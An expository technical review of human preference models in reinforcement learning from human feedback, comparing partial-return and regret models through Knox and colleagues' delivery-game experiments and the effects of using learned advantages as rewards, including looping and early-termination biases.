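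Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known language model applications use segments of length one. This does no harm if each answer ends the task, because there are no later rewards to discount, but it matters when an answer affects the rest of a conversation. Giving the learner the discount factor solves the problem, but only if the value is correct. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that a wrong discount factor can cause very large errors in the related problem of inferring a reward from demonstrations.

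### Richer comparisons

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) reached a more favourable result for partial return in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* by letting raters compare segments of any length. They proved that, with Bradley–Terry errors and a known discount factor, partial-return comparisons determine the exact reward of every possible transition. For example, a rater can compare a single step with an empty segment, whose partial return is 0. The difference between the two partial returns is the reward of that step, which can therefore be calculated from the choice probability. Comparing segments of different lengths also reveals a constant added to the reward, because the constant counts once for each step.

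This is consistent with Knox and colleagues, whose definition allows only segments of equal length. The failure depends on both the model and the data, so engineers can sometimes fix it by changing what raters compare. It is hardly practical to ask a person to judge an empty clip, but people can compare clips of different lengths.

Skalse and colleagues also considered raters who compare probability distributions over whole trajectories, which economists call lotteries. In the earlier example, the rater could compare the safe result with an even chance of the win or the loss. A rater who never errs would choose the gamble if the win is worth 11 and the safe result if the win is worth 9. Such answers reveal cardinal information without relying on mistakes. They determine the reward except for its scale, its values on transitions the agent can never reach, and changes known as potential shaping.

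Potential shaping gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward of every move. Along a whole trajectory, these additions cancel except for the first state's number, so they don't change which policy is best.

A long segment can partly substitute for a lottery because, as Marklund and Van Roy observe, it mixes many outcomes, and how often each one occurs plays the part of its probability. If an agent faced the same gamble repeatedly, a segment with as many wins as losses would have a positive partial return when a win is worth 11 and a negative one when it is worth 9. Knox and colleagues found a related effect in 30 simulated tasks without chance or errors. The partial-return model improved greatly as segments grew from 1 to 20 steps, and at 20 steps it did as well as the regret model or slightly better.

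Partial return also has an advantage when the environment changes. In the lottery example, regret comparisons show that buying the 2-dollar ticket loses 1 dollar on average, but they can't distinguish it from a ticket that always pays 1 dollar. If the chance of winning 1,000 dollars rose to 1 in 100, buying the real ticket would gain 8 dollars on average, but a learner that had inferred the fixed payout would still refuse to buy. Skalse and colleagues proved that when rewards can depend on the next state, knowing the optimal advantages puts no limit on the average reward of an action whose transition probabilities have changed. Partial-return comparisons that determine the reward of each outcome don't have this weakness.

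### What the theorem takes for granted

In all but very small tasks, no one can compare every pair of segments even once. Knox and colleagues counted nearly 30 million pairs of three-step segments in a single ten-by-ten grid. Their simulations show that the regret model still helps with limited data, though less than the theorem might suggest. They tested the regret and partial-return models on 100 random tasks, training each model on comparisons from a simulated rater that followed the same model. With 30 comparisons, the regret model gave near-optimal policies in 83 tasks and the partial-return model in 73. With 3,000, the figures were 96 and 91.

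The proof also assumes that the learner can choose from all possible rewards. A real learner has a limited set, and if no reward in it reproduces the rater's choices, the best-fitting one may not have the right optimal policies. Computing regret exactly is also hard, because the learner has to solve the whole task again for each reward it considers. Knox and colleagues instead approximated the optimal values by taking the best results from a fixed collection of policies.

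A less obvious assumption is that the agent can act optimally everywhere. If it can't, you can't tell from a list of the best actions which mistakes matter most. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) describes this problem for language models. One model might correct a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while another improves the style of its answers on two. Counting preferred answers favours the second model, although the first is more useful. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method using only ordinal comparisons of answers can always find the best model among those available.

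Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, showed that the loss can be large. They treat training as choosing which of a model's existing skills to apply to each prompt, when the model cannot tell all prompts apart. Even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, the best available model can outperform the trained one by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of skills. Switching to regret would not help, because the regret and partial-return models make the same predictions for complete answers to the same prompt.

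Whitfill and Slocum's solution is to ask for cardinal information directly. In more than 25,000 comparisons, five people stated how much they would pay for the better of two answers. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. Some of that gain is unsurprising, since only the first model learned from stated amounts, but the result suggests that people can provide information about strength of preference that their choices leave out.

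Finally, the theorem assumes that the rater judges by regret. Marklund and Van Roy give an example of what can happen when the rater doesn't. An agent is in a good state, where each step it stays gives a small negative reward, say -0.1. Moving to a bad state gives a reward of 0, but every step taken there gives -1. A rater who judges single steps by partial return prefers moving over staying. A learner that treats this preference as a judgement of regret learns that moving is optimal, and sends the agent to the bad state. In Knox and colleagues' simulations, using the regret model on partial-return comparisons did more harm than using the partial-return model on regret comparisons.

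### A reason to want regret

The identifiability proof assumes that people judge by regret, so it cannot show that they do. Knox and colleagues describe this part of their work as normative, meaning that it concerns which model one would want raters to follow, given how much their answers would then reveal. The result is a reason to train raters or reword questions so that answers fit the regret model better, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to do.

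Marklund and Van Roy proved that, under their assumptions, comparisons based on bootstrapped return also reveal the goal, so regret is not the only identifiable model. If people judged by partial return, a learner would do better to use that model and add comparisons that resolve what it leaves ambiguous, such as those between segments of different lengths, than to use an identifiable model that describes their judgments wrongly.

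## Which model fits the comparisons people make

To find out how people judge segments, researchers need a task with known rewards, because they can't calculate partial return or regret otherwise. Knox and colleagues therefore created a delivery game, taught paid participants its rewards and asked them to compare short drives.

### The delivery game

A yellow van moves around a ten-by-ten grid, one cell at a time. Reaching the destination earns 50 dollars and hitting a sheep costs 50, and either one ends the game. Any other move costs 1 dollar on white road and 2 on brick. Some cells hold a coin, which adds 1 dollar, or a roadblock, which takes 1 away. Coins never disappear, but a coin can at best cancel the cost of the road, so driving in circles earns nothing. A move into a house or off the map leaves the van where it is, and the road cost still applies. The best plan from every cell ends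 at the destination.

The team designed the game so that bad driving is easy to spot but the best route is often hard to find. This makes the game a fairly tough test for the regret model, which assumes that raters recognize optimal behaviour.

The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and each earned a flat $5. They read that the goal was to make as much money as possible for the van. They then practised on small maps that each taught one or two rules, and drove twice on the real map. Afterwards, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, nearly all three steps long, and answered "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". The team discarded the "can't tell" answers.

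It also discarded 93 of the 143 participants, 58 for scoring too low on a quiz about the rules and another 35 for preferring, at least once, a segment that hit a sheep to one that didn't. That left 50 people and 1,812 comparisons. The filter is severe, but it doesn't obviously favour either model, because hitting a sheep is terrible under both.

Knox and colleagues deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree, so the pairs were not a random sample of driving. They collected 1,437 of the comparisons in a first round and tried to learn the payoffs from those alone. On a scale where random driving scores 0 and optimal driving scores 1, the regret model produced a policy that scored 0.999, while the partial-return model's policy scored −12.7.

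The cause was the ambiguity about adding a constant to every reward, which arose because both vans in each pair had made the same number of ordinary moves. The team ran a second round solely to help the partial-return model, adding pairs in which only one van finished the game and pairs in which both finished but at different times. When the team later removed only the segments that ended early, the partial-return score fell back to −12.7. The main results use both rounds, so they compare regret with partial return after this fix.

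### How well each model predicted the answers

The first test was whether anything besides partial return affected people's choices. In a game without chance, the difference in regret between two segments has two parts:

$$\text{regret}_d(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}_d(\sigma_1) = \left(\sum_{\sigma_1} r_t - \sum_{\sigma_2} r_t\right) + \left(\Delta V_{\sigma_1} - \Delta V_{\sigma_2}\right).$$

Here $\Delta V_\sigma$ is the value of a segment's end state minus the value of its start state, or how much the van's position improved. If people judged only by partial return, this improvement would not affect their choices among pairs with the same difference in partial return. There was enough data to check this only for pairs whose partial returns differed by 1 dollar or by 2 dollars. In both groups, people tended to choose the van whose position had improved more, with a rank correlation of at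 least 0.3. A correlation that strong would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

Knox and colleagues then compared the models' overall fit. For each model, they estimated only the scale of the rewards from nine tenths of the comparisons and measured the cross-entropy loss on the remaining tenth. They repeated this ten times, testing on each comparison once. They also fitted a more flexible model that could put any weight on a segment's start value, partial return and end value.

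| Model | Weight on start value | Weight on partial return | Weight on end value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.620 |
| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.573 |
| Fitted weights | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.548 |

Regret fits better than partial return, but the gap is modest. Partial return's loss of 0.620 means that it gave people's actual answers a probability of about 54% on (geometric) average, while regret's loss of 0.573 corresponds to about 56%. No model could have had a loss close to zero, because each "same" answer gives any model a loss of at least 0.69, and the team had picked many contested pairs. Over 1,812 comparisons, the total gap is about 85 units of log-likelihood, which would be overwhelming evidence if the answers were independent. They came from only 50 people, so the evidence is weaker. Allowing for a constant chance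 of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, improved none of the fits.

The fitted weights are much closer to those of regret than to those of partial return, and the weight on the end value is almost exactly what regret requires. But people gave the start value only about half the weight that regret gives it, so they seem to give a segment some credit for having started in a good place. In the small grid with D3 as the goal, regret predicts a tie between a segment that goes from B1 to C2 and one that enters the goal from C3 and stays there. The fitted weights give them scores of −1.76 and −0.47, so people would favour the segment that reaches the goal.

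The main rival to regret is the bootstrapped return of Marklund and Van Roy, which amounts to weights of 0, 1 and 1. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same score as its model of human choice. The fitted weight on the start value is −0.53, about halfway between the 0 of this model and the −1 of regret. So the delivery data clearly show that people care where a segment ends, but leave unclear how much they correct for where it began.

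The main advantage of the bootstrapped return is that it tolerates false beliefs, but this is hard to test in a game whose rules everyone has just learned. *SP3O* proposes that raters judge by what the policy they are watching will do next. That is also hard to test here, because the team assembled its first-round segments from all possible three-step drives, and no single policy produced them.

### Learning the payoffs with successor features

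A model that predicts people's answers well is useful only if it leads to good policies. To test whether it does, Knox and colleagues had a learning algorithm infer the hidden payoffs from the comparisons, then measured how well the resulting policy drove under the true payoffs.

Under the partial-return model this is straightforward. To avoid solving the whole game again for every set of payoffs that the regret model tries, the team used successor features, a method that Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2016. It works as follows:

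1. Describe each move by a short list of features $\phi$, such as whether it crosses brick or reaches the destination. The delivery game needs six. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, $r = w \cdot \phi$, and the weights $w$ are the unknown payoffs.
2. Take a fixed policy $\pi$ and calculate, once, how much of each feature to expect from each state onwards. These totals are the successor features, $\psi^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi_t\right]$.
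3. The value of that policy under any payoffs is now a simple multiplication, $V^\pi(s) = w \cdot \psi^\pi(s)$.
4. Do the same for a collection of policies, and use the highest value as an estimate of the optimal one: $V^*(s) \approx \max_\pi w \cdot \psi^\pi(s)$. Estimate $Q^*$ in the same way.

Suppose one policy reaches the destination after six moves on white road, and another after four moves on brick. Under the true payoffs they are worth 50 − 6 = 44 and 50 − 8 = 42, so the estimate of $V^*$ is the larger value, 44. If the algorithm tries a payoff of −1 for brick, the second route's value and the estimate both rise to 46, without any new planning. The estimate can be too low if the collection lacks the best route, but it is never too high. Training needs a smooth function, so in practice the team replaced the maximum with a weighted average dominated by the largest values.

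To build the collection, the researchers drew payoffs at random, found the optimal policy for each draw, and stopped when 300 draws in a row produced nothing new. This gave 70 sets of successor features. They removed any policy that was also optimal under the true payoffs, because nobody would have such a policy in advance in a real application.

With all 1,812 comparisons, both models led to near-optimal driving, meaning a score above 0.9. The team also divided the data into smaller shares and learned from each separately. With shares of about 18 to 91 comparisons, the regret model reached near-optimal driving more often. The difference in scores was statistically significant for shares of 36 and 91, but not for shares of 18. With 181 comparisons or more, both models always reached near-optimal driving, although the regret model's policies still scored slightly higher in nearly every case.

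The learned payoffs also transferred to 100 other maps with the same rules. On those maps, the regret model did better than the partial-return model at some share sizes and about equally well at others. With shares of about 91 and 362 comparisons, the partial-return model failed roughly twice as often as the regret model.

In this game, the regret model therefore helped more by reducing the number of comparisons needed than by improving the best achievable result. Knox and colleagues' follow-up paper examines why partial return does so well with enough data, despite fitting people's answers worse. A better fit also did not guarantee better driving. The model with fitted weights predicted people's answers best, but at every size of share, the regret model's policies did at least as well as that model's. They also did at least as well as those of a model that adds the value of the end state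 to partial return and ignores the start state.

The algorithm was not ready for larger problems. It requires knowing the features that make up the reward, which is easy for a game with sheep and coins but not for a robot that sees through a camera. Each policy in the collection requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem, and the policies must be varied enough that at least one does reasonably well under whatever payoffs the algorithm tries. There is no established way to choose them. Even in the delivery game, training took longer than with partial return, and the loss repeatedly fell then spiked, so the team kept the payoffs from the best point in training instead of the last. Knox and colleagues suggested that a neural network could learn the features, but left this to later work.

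### The same test with simulated raters

The regret model may have produced better policies because people judge by something close to regret, or because comparisons based on regret carry more information no matter who makes them. Knox and colleagues also used simulated raters on 100 tasks. These results isolate the second effect, because each model learned from a rater that followed it perfectly. The tasks were delivery maps, 3 to 15 cells wide and 5 to 10 high, with random payoffs and obstacles. The table shows on how many maps each model reached near-optimal driving.

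| Comparisons | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 51 | 66 | 83 | 90 | 97 | 95 | 96 |
| Partial return | 41 | 52 | 73 | 80 | 86 | 90 | 91 |

With simulated answers, the regret model led at every number of comparisons tested. The team ran two significance tests at each number, one with errors in the answers and one without. Of these 14 tests, 12 favoured regret, and the two exceptions used only three comparisons. Regret would therefore have an advantage in this kind of game even if people followed both models equally well, so the policies learned from human comparisons are not by themselves evidence about how people judge. The prediction losses are better evidence.

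### Other people and other games

The human evidence comes from one small game with no randomness. Participants also knew the payoffs, unlike real raters of a robot. The researchers needed known payoffs to calculate regret, but this meant people were applying a goal they had just learned. If some of them disliked hitting a sheep more than losing $50, the models would have used the wrong rewards for them.

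The way participants were taught the game may have favored the regret model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later used the same delivery game and describe their first experiment as following the original teaching procedure. Its practice rounds showed each route's "opportunity cost", the money lost by not taking the best route, which is the route's regret. Participants were asked "Which shows better behavior?", which sounds more like a question about decisions than about money. If the original participants had the same display and question, both could have made them more likely to judge routes by regret.

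Later experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues remove most of this worry. They are the closest thing to a replication, although several of the same researchers ran them. Three control groups learned the game while seeing only a running score, which is the partial return, and answered the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?" One of these groups compared segments from a different game, in which a spaceship flies to Earth past asteroids, with different payoffs. Always choosing the segment with less regret predicted 69%, 70% and 73% of the answers in the three groups, while always choosing the one with the higher partial return predicted 54%, 55% and 60%. Most of the segments consisted of random moves, so this gap does not depend on picking contested pairs.

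The groups had only nine or ten people each. More importantly, both segments in every pair began in the same cell, so regret and the bootstrapped return (partial return plus end value) make identical predictions. The experiments confirm that people consider where a segment leaves the agent as well as the rewards in it. They cannot show whether people also correct for where the segment began, which is what distinguishes regret from the bootstrapped return.

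They also leave open whether people judge decisions or outcomes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had a control group of ten people for the version of the game with random tunnels. The rule based on decision quality predicted 66% of the group's answers. The rule based on the change in expected return, which counts luck, predicted 68%, but a difference that small means little with ten people.

Other accounts of how people judge segments have not been tested on these data. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mention a 2023 model by Kim and colleagues in which some moments of a segment count more than others and the reward at each moment can depend on what came before. Someone who remembers a near miss with a sheep more vividly than three ordinary moves would fit that model better than the regret or partial return model.

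### Teaching people to follow a model

If people follow a model only roughly, engineers can look for a better model or try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to move some groups' answers toward partial return and others' toward regret. The table shows the share of answers that each model's simple rule predicted in the control group and in the group the researchers tried to influence.

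| Method | Partial return: control → influenced | Regret: control → influenced |
|---|---|---|
| Display the score during comparisons | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Train people, same game | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Train people, then switch games | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Reword the question | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

In the condition that displayed the score, people saw each segment's partial return or regret next to it but were not told to use the number. This was only a proof of concept, because a designer who could calculate those numbers would not need raters. The control group has 50 people and 1,793 comparisons, which is so close to the size of the original study that the data is probably mostly the same.

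Training is more practical. Ten people per group learned to calculate either partial return or regret, practised on 18 pairs and received feedback on 12 of them. The partial-return group then answered "which path has the highest score so far?", while the regret group chose the path with the "biggest possible final score". Both groups' choices moved significantly towards the model they had been taught. But the training and the new question were introduced together, so the experiment does not separate their effects. Regret training may also have taught people the game itself. Only 1 of 11 people in that group failed the checks on understanding and attention, compared with 9 of 19 in each of the control and partial-return groups.

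Partial-return training on the delivery game carried over when people compared segments from the spaceship game, but regret training did not. The regret group reported more difficulty focusing and less confidence in working out the score. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning two games and a harder calculation tired people out, and suggest teaching regret as a quick intuition instead. Regret training also had less room to shift people's comparisons, since untrained people already leaned towards regret.

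Rewording the question was the easiest method and had the weakest effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers significantly towards partial return, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no detectable effect in either the ordinary delivery game or the version with tunnels.

In most of these experiments, payoffs learned from the influenced answers led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned from the control group's answers. The clear exception was training on partial return in the delivery game, probably because too few of the random pairs showed a van reaching the destination early. Adding 50 artificial comparisons of that kind improved the results. Regret training also led to better policies in the spaceship game, even though it hadn't made the answers fit regret better, which suggests some of these gains are noise.

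All of this trains raters to suit the learning method, although RLHF is meant to adapt to what people want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that their interventions change only how people turn their goals into answers. Their experiments cannot confirm this, because the instructions gave everyone the same goal, making money. When raters bring their own goals, a rule such as "choose the highest score so far" could stop them from reporting something they care about.

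The trainees' opinions suggest that the risk is greater for partial return. After the comparisons, they rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average rating in the delivery game was 4.2 for partial return and 6.3 for regret, and in the spaceship game it was 4.8 and 6.6. People trained on partial return often gave answers they disagreed with, while for those trained on regret, following the rule mostly meant doing more consistently what they already thought was right.

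## What happens when a learned advantage is used as a reward

People's comparisons fit the regret model better than the partial-return model, yet many systems built on the partial-return model still learn good policies. In 2023, Knox and colleagues offered an explanation. If raters judge by regret, these systems learn an approximation of the optimal advantage and mistakenly use it as a reward. This often does little harm, because the exact optimal advantage is an unusually good reward. But an approximate one can make an agent avoid finishing its task, or finish when it should continue.

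### One loss for both models

Both preference models are cases of the same formula, in which a function $g$ gives each transition a score:

$$P_g(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\left(\sum_{\sigma_1} g - \sum_{\sigma_2} g\right).$$

The function $g$ is the reward $r$ if raters follow partial return, and the optimal advantage $A^*$ if they follow regret. In both cases, the engineer trains a network $\hat g$ on the same kind of data with the same cross-entropy loss. Whether $\hat g$ approximates $r$ or $A^*$ therefore depends on how the raters judge, whichever model the engineer assumes.

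In the grid where each action has a true reward of −1, a network trained on comparisons based on regret would learn to score a step towards the goal as 0, waiting as −1 and a step away as −2. An engineer who assumes the comparisons reflect partial return treats these scores as rewards and runs reinforcement learning on them, as two-stage methods such as P-IQL do. If the engineer assumes regret instead, the agent can skip reinforcement learning and take the highest-scoring action in each state.

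This explanation only applies if the network can represent the advantage, so it doesn't explain why partial return succeeded in the delivery game. There, the learner could only assign payoffs to six features of a move, such as crossing brick. A move on white road has the same features whether it goes toward the destination or away from it, so no set of payoffs could have reproduced the difference in advantage.

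### Why the exact advantage works

Suppose the network learns $A^*$ perfectly, and the agent receives $A^*(s,a)$ as its reward. Knox and colleagues prove that the optimal policies stay the same:

1. No action has a positive optimal advantage, so no policy can have a return above 0.
2. Every state has at least one action with an optimal advantage of 0. An agent that always takes such an action has a return of exactly 0, so the optimal value of every state is 0.
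3. The value of an action is its reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The second part is now 0, which leaves

$$Q^*_{\text{new}}(s,a) = A^*(s,a) + \gamma \cdot 0 = A^*(s,a).$$

4. The best actions under the new reward are therefore those with the highest optimal advantage, which were also the best actions under the original reward.

The third step also makes the agent's discount factor irrelevant. In the earlier choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 three steps later, waiting is worth 1.46 if the task's true discount factor is 0.9. The optimal advantage is therefore 0 for waiting and −0.46 for taking the smaller reward. An agent that receives these numbers as rewards will wait even if its own discount factor is 0. The true discount factor still matters, but the rater has already taken it into account.

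The proof and the identifiability theorem need the same extra condition, which rules out tasks where an agent can postpone a reward forever without penalty. A similar result holds in maximum entropy control, where the agent also gains value from acting randomly.

### The best possible shaping

The result is closely related to potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward of each transition. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged, because it lowers the optimal value of every action in a state by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward and adding a constant, no other change to transition rewards preserves the optimal policies in every discounted task.

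Now let the potential be the optimal value, $\Phi(s) = V^*(s)$. The shaped reward of a transition is

$$r + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s).$$

This shaped reward is the negated deterministic regret of the transition. Its average over the possible next states is $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, or $A^*(s,a)$. In the grid, the shaped reward is −1 + (−1) − (−2) = 0 for the step from C2 to C3 and −1 + (−3) − (−2) = −2 for the step from C2 to B2.

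The shaping terms cancel along a trajectory except at its two ends. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that the term for the last state also disappears in the long run if future rewards are discounted and the potential is bounded. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that the potential must be 0 in terminal states if a task can end. The optimal value meets this condition because no reward follows a terminal state.

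Ng and colleagues recommended $V^*$ as a potential because it leaves little to learn. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) objects that this is circular, since an engineer would have to solve the task to know $V^*$. Regret comparisons can avoid this problem because the raters judge which actions are optimal.

Using $A^*$ as the reward also makes further reinforcement learning redundant, because $A^*$ already includes the long-term consequences of actions that reinforcement learning is meant to work out. Running it anyway uses computation and often requires the agent to try bad actions, yet it produces a policy that the agent could have followed from the start.

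If engineers do run reinforcement learning with a learned advantage as the reward, the shaping at least makes it faster. Knox and colleagues tested this with Q-learning, an algorithm that tries actions and updates its estimate of $Q$ after each step. They used 100 random grid tasks and learned an advantage for each from 100,000 error-free simulated comparisons. Q-learning was slowest with the true reward, faster with the exact advantage and fastest with the learned one. The advantage penalizes a bad move immediately, whereas with the true reward a learner may have to reach the goal many times before it can tell good moves from bad ones far from the goal.

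Surprisingly, the approximation did better than the exact advantage. The tuning may have helped it, because the team chose the Q-learning settings using ten learned advantages already known to produce optimal policies.

### When going in circles pays

A real network does not learn $A^*$ exactly. Even with unlimited data, comparisons of equally long segments don't determine the value of a constant $c$ added to every score. The constant doesn't affect an agent that takes the highest-scoring action, since it shifts all the scores equally. But an agent that treats the scores as rewards collects $c$ at every step.

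Suppose an agent in the grid can enter the goal from C3, or go down to C2 and come back. The table shows its rewards for different values of the constant.

| | $c = 0$ | $c = 0.5$ | $c = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the goal from C3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Go from C3 to C2 | −2 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Return from C2 to C3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Total for one loop | −2 | −1 | 1 |

If $c = 1.5$, entering the goal earns 1.5 once, but the agent earns 1 every time it goes around the loop. Without discounting, it can collect an unlimited return by never finishing. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action still enters the goal.

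A positive score on one step of a loop is not necessarily a problem. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* notes that correct shaping can also reward individual steps of a loop, but an agent can't raise its total shaping reward by looping. Without discounting, the shaping terms around a loop cancel, so $A^*$ preserves the loop's true penalty, which is 1 per step in the grid. Looping therefore increases the total reward when $c$ exceeds 1.

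Discounting reduces the problem. With $c = 1.5$, waiting in C3 earns 0.5 per step. If the agent's discount factor is 0.9, waiting forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, which is still better than entering the goal. With a discount factor of 0.5, waiting forever is worth only 1, so the agent enters the goal.

A negative constant has the opposite effect. Suppose each step earns 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, so the agent should keep moving between C2 and C3 forever. Those moves have an advantage of 0, and entering the goal has an advantage of −9. If $c = -1.5$, moving back and forth forever is worth −15 and entering the goal immediately is worth −10.5, so the agent ends the task when it should continue.

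Researchers had seen such problems before with other kinds of human input. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) studied trainers who watched an agent and rewarded it directly. The trainers tended to give positive rewards, so agents that valued the distant future could collect more reward by circling than by reaching the goal. Knox and Stone called these loops "positive circuits".

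*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) described the same problem in agents that learn a reward from demonstrations. In its example, the agent earns 0.3 for moving from the first state to the second, about 0 for moving back and 0.477 for reaching the goal from the second state. With a discount factor of 0.99, going straight to the goal earns a total of 0.77, but returning once to the first state on the way earns 1.06. The paper also found that rewards that are always negative can make agents end a task early.

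### Comparing what happens after the end

Knox and colleagues' main remedy is to let segments continue after a task has ended. The agent then stays in an absorbing state, which it can't leave, and gets a reward of 0 at every further step. They had already used such segments to repair the partial-return model, and the segments also help when raters judge by regret.

Suppose one segment enters the goal from C3 and stays there for a second step, while another goes from B1 to C2. Both have zero regret, so raters choose each half the time. If the learned advantage includes a constant of 1.5, the first segment scores 1.5 + 0 and the second 1.5 + 1.5, so the model predicts that 82% of raters will prefer the second. Only a constant of 0 predicts the even split, so training pushes the constant towards 0.

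The team tested this on 30 random grid tasks with simulated comparisons of three-step segments. Including the extra transitions brought the best score in each state closer to 0 at every dataset size, and more so with more comparisons, but did not bring it all the way. Agents that used the scores as rewards performed poorly without these transitions and much better with them. (One figure caption attributes the improvement to agents that took the highest-scoring action, but the main text and an appendix contradict it.)

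Kostrikov and colleagues used a related remedy when learning from demonstrations. They used whether the expert reached the end of an episode to learn the reward that follows it, instead of setting that reward to 0, so finishing could be either good or bad.

Another remedy is to give every episode the same length, which makes the constant harmless. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017. Knox and colleagues suggest that poor results on tasks of varying length may partly explain why the practice is common, but Christiano and colleagues gave a different reason. They wanted the agent to learn only from human feedback, and ending an episode when a robot falls over also gives the agent information about the task. They replaced such endings with penalties that the agent had to learn, and hid the ends of Atari games from it.

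An engineer could also subtract each state's best score from all the scores in that state, so that the best action always scores 0, as the proof requires. In 90 small grid tasks, this removed every difference between using the scores as rewards and taking the highest-scoring action. But Knox and colleagues advise against it because it can be harmful if raters judge by partial return. In the grid, it would turn every learned reward into 0, as would normalizing the rewards to a mean of zero.

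### Predicting which method does better

The bias doesn't always hurt. If the most profitable loop earns a positive total, an agent that uses the scores as rewards never finishes, which is right for a task that should continue forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent always finishes, which is right for a task that should end. Acting on the scores directly avoids this bias but remains vulnerable to individual errors, such as a wrong action with the highest score. Knox and colleagues therefore predicted which method would do at least as well as the other:

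| Total for the most profitable loop | The optimal policy ends the task | The optimal policy never ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Take the highest-scoring action | Use the scores as rewards |
| Negative | Use the scores as rewards | Take the highest-scoring action |

(The table in their paper lists the methods the other way round, which contradicts the explanation in the text.)

They tested the hypothesis on 90 grids, each at most five cells high and two wide. They varied the number of simulated comparisons (10, 100 or 1,000), the length of the segments (one or two steps) and whether the raters made errors, giving 1,080 runs. The two methods performed equally well in 1,005 of them. Of the other 75 runs, 73 matched the hypothesis, and in the remaining two both methods were close to optimal.

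This is good evidence that loops explain the differences, but not independent confirmation, because the hypothesis came from a detailed analysis of 90 small grids, apparently the same ones. The hypothesis is also hard to apply in advance, because an engineer would need to find the highest-reward loop and know whether the task should end. Knox and colleagues had not worked out what makes a loop's total reward positive or negative. They warned that even with transitions from absorbing states, a learned advantage often gives agents an arbitrary bias towards or against finishing.

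### Reward models for language models

Knox and colleagues also used their argument to reinterpret the training of language models. In a conversation, the state is the text so far and an action is a whole reply, after which the user responds. Developers trained systems such as ChatGPT, Sparrow and Llama 2 in the usual two stages, with a reward model that scores each reply.

If raters judge by partial return, the score is the immediate reward of a reply. Training should then maximize the total reward over the conversation, but it usually treats each reply as a separate task, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. Knox and colleagues call this an "unexplained decision".

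If raters judge by regret, the score is the reply's advantage, which already includes its effect on the rest of the conversation. Choosing the reply with the highest score is then correct for any discount factor, so it is no longer necessary to explain why the discount would be zero.

Suppose a user makes an ambiguous request. Guessing what the user meant earns a reward of 1 immediately and nothing later, while asking a clarifying question earns nothing now but 3 on the next turn. Without discounting, asking has an advantage of 0 and guessing has an advantage of −2. Raters who follow partial return would choose the guess 73% of the time, so training would teach the model to guess. If the raters followed regret instead, they would choose the question 88% of the time, and the same training would teach the model to ask.

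The advantage here applies to the whole reply. PPO builds a reply from tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a reward only after the last one. Knox and colleagues regard this as one way to search for a reply with a high score. There are far too many possible replies to score them all, so a search is still necessary. This makes reinforcement learning useful here, though it is redundant in a small grid.

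The new interpretation makes the procedure more coherent but doesn't change the code or the resulting model, so researchers can't tell from the model's success which interpretation is correct. To test the new interpretation, they would have to study how people compare replies in the middle of a conversation. The 2023 paper used only comparisons from simulated raters in grid tasks.

The interpretation also matters only when the conversation continues. If each answer ends the task, the two preference models give the same predictions, and there are no later rewards, so the zero discount needs no explanation. In a longer conversation, the regret model assumes that raters can anticipate how the user would respond and how the best later replies would go.

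Comparisons of replies also reveal less than comparisons between segments that start in different states. If raters only compare replies to the same prompt, adding a constant to the scores of all replies to that prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences, even if the constant differs between prompts. The reward model could therefore have learned either $Q^*$ or $A^*$. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* notes that such a constant makes no difference when each prompt is a separate decision, but affects later states when a task has several steps. If developers added up the scores over a conversation, the language model might learn to prolong conversations or cut them short, for the same reason that an agent in a grid goes in circles or finishes too early.

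This suggests a practical reason for the zero discount that doesn't depend on how raters judge. Knox and Stone had already recommended ignoring future rewards in tasks that end at a goal, because trainers give mostly positive rewards, which could otherwise encourage the agent to loop. They noted that earlier systems trained by human reward also discounted future rewards unusually heavily, and that one, TAMER, ignored them completely.

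The 2023 interpretation concerns reward models trained on human comparisons. Developers have since made much of their progress in mathematics and programming with rewards based on automatically checking whether an answer is correct. The interpretation does not apply to these rewards, because they are not inferred from comparisons. It remains relevant to tasks such as teaching and customer service, where reliable checks are hard to build and developers still depend on people's judgements.

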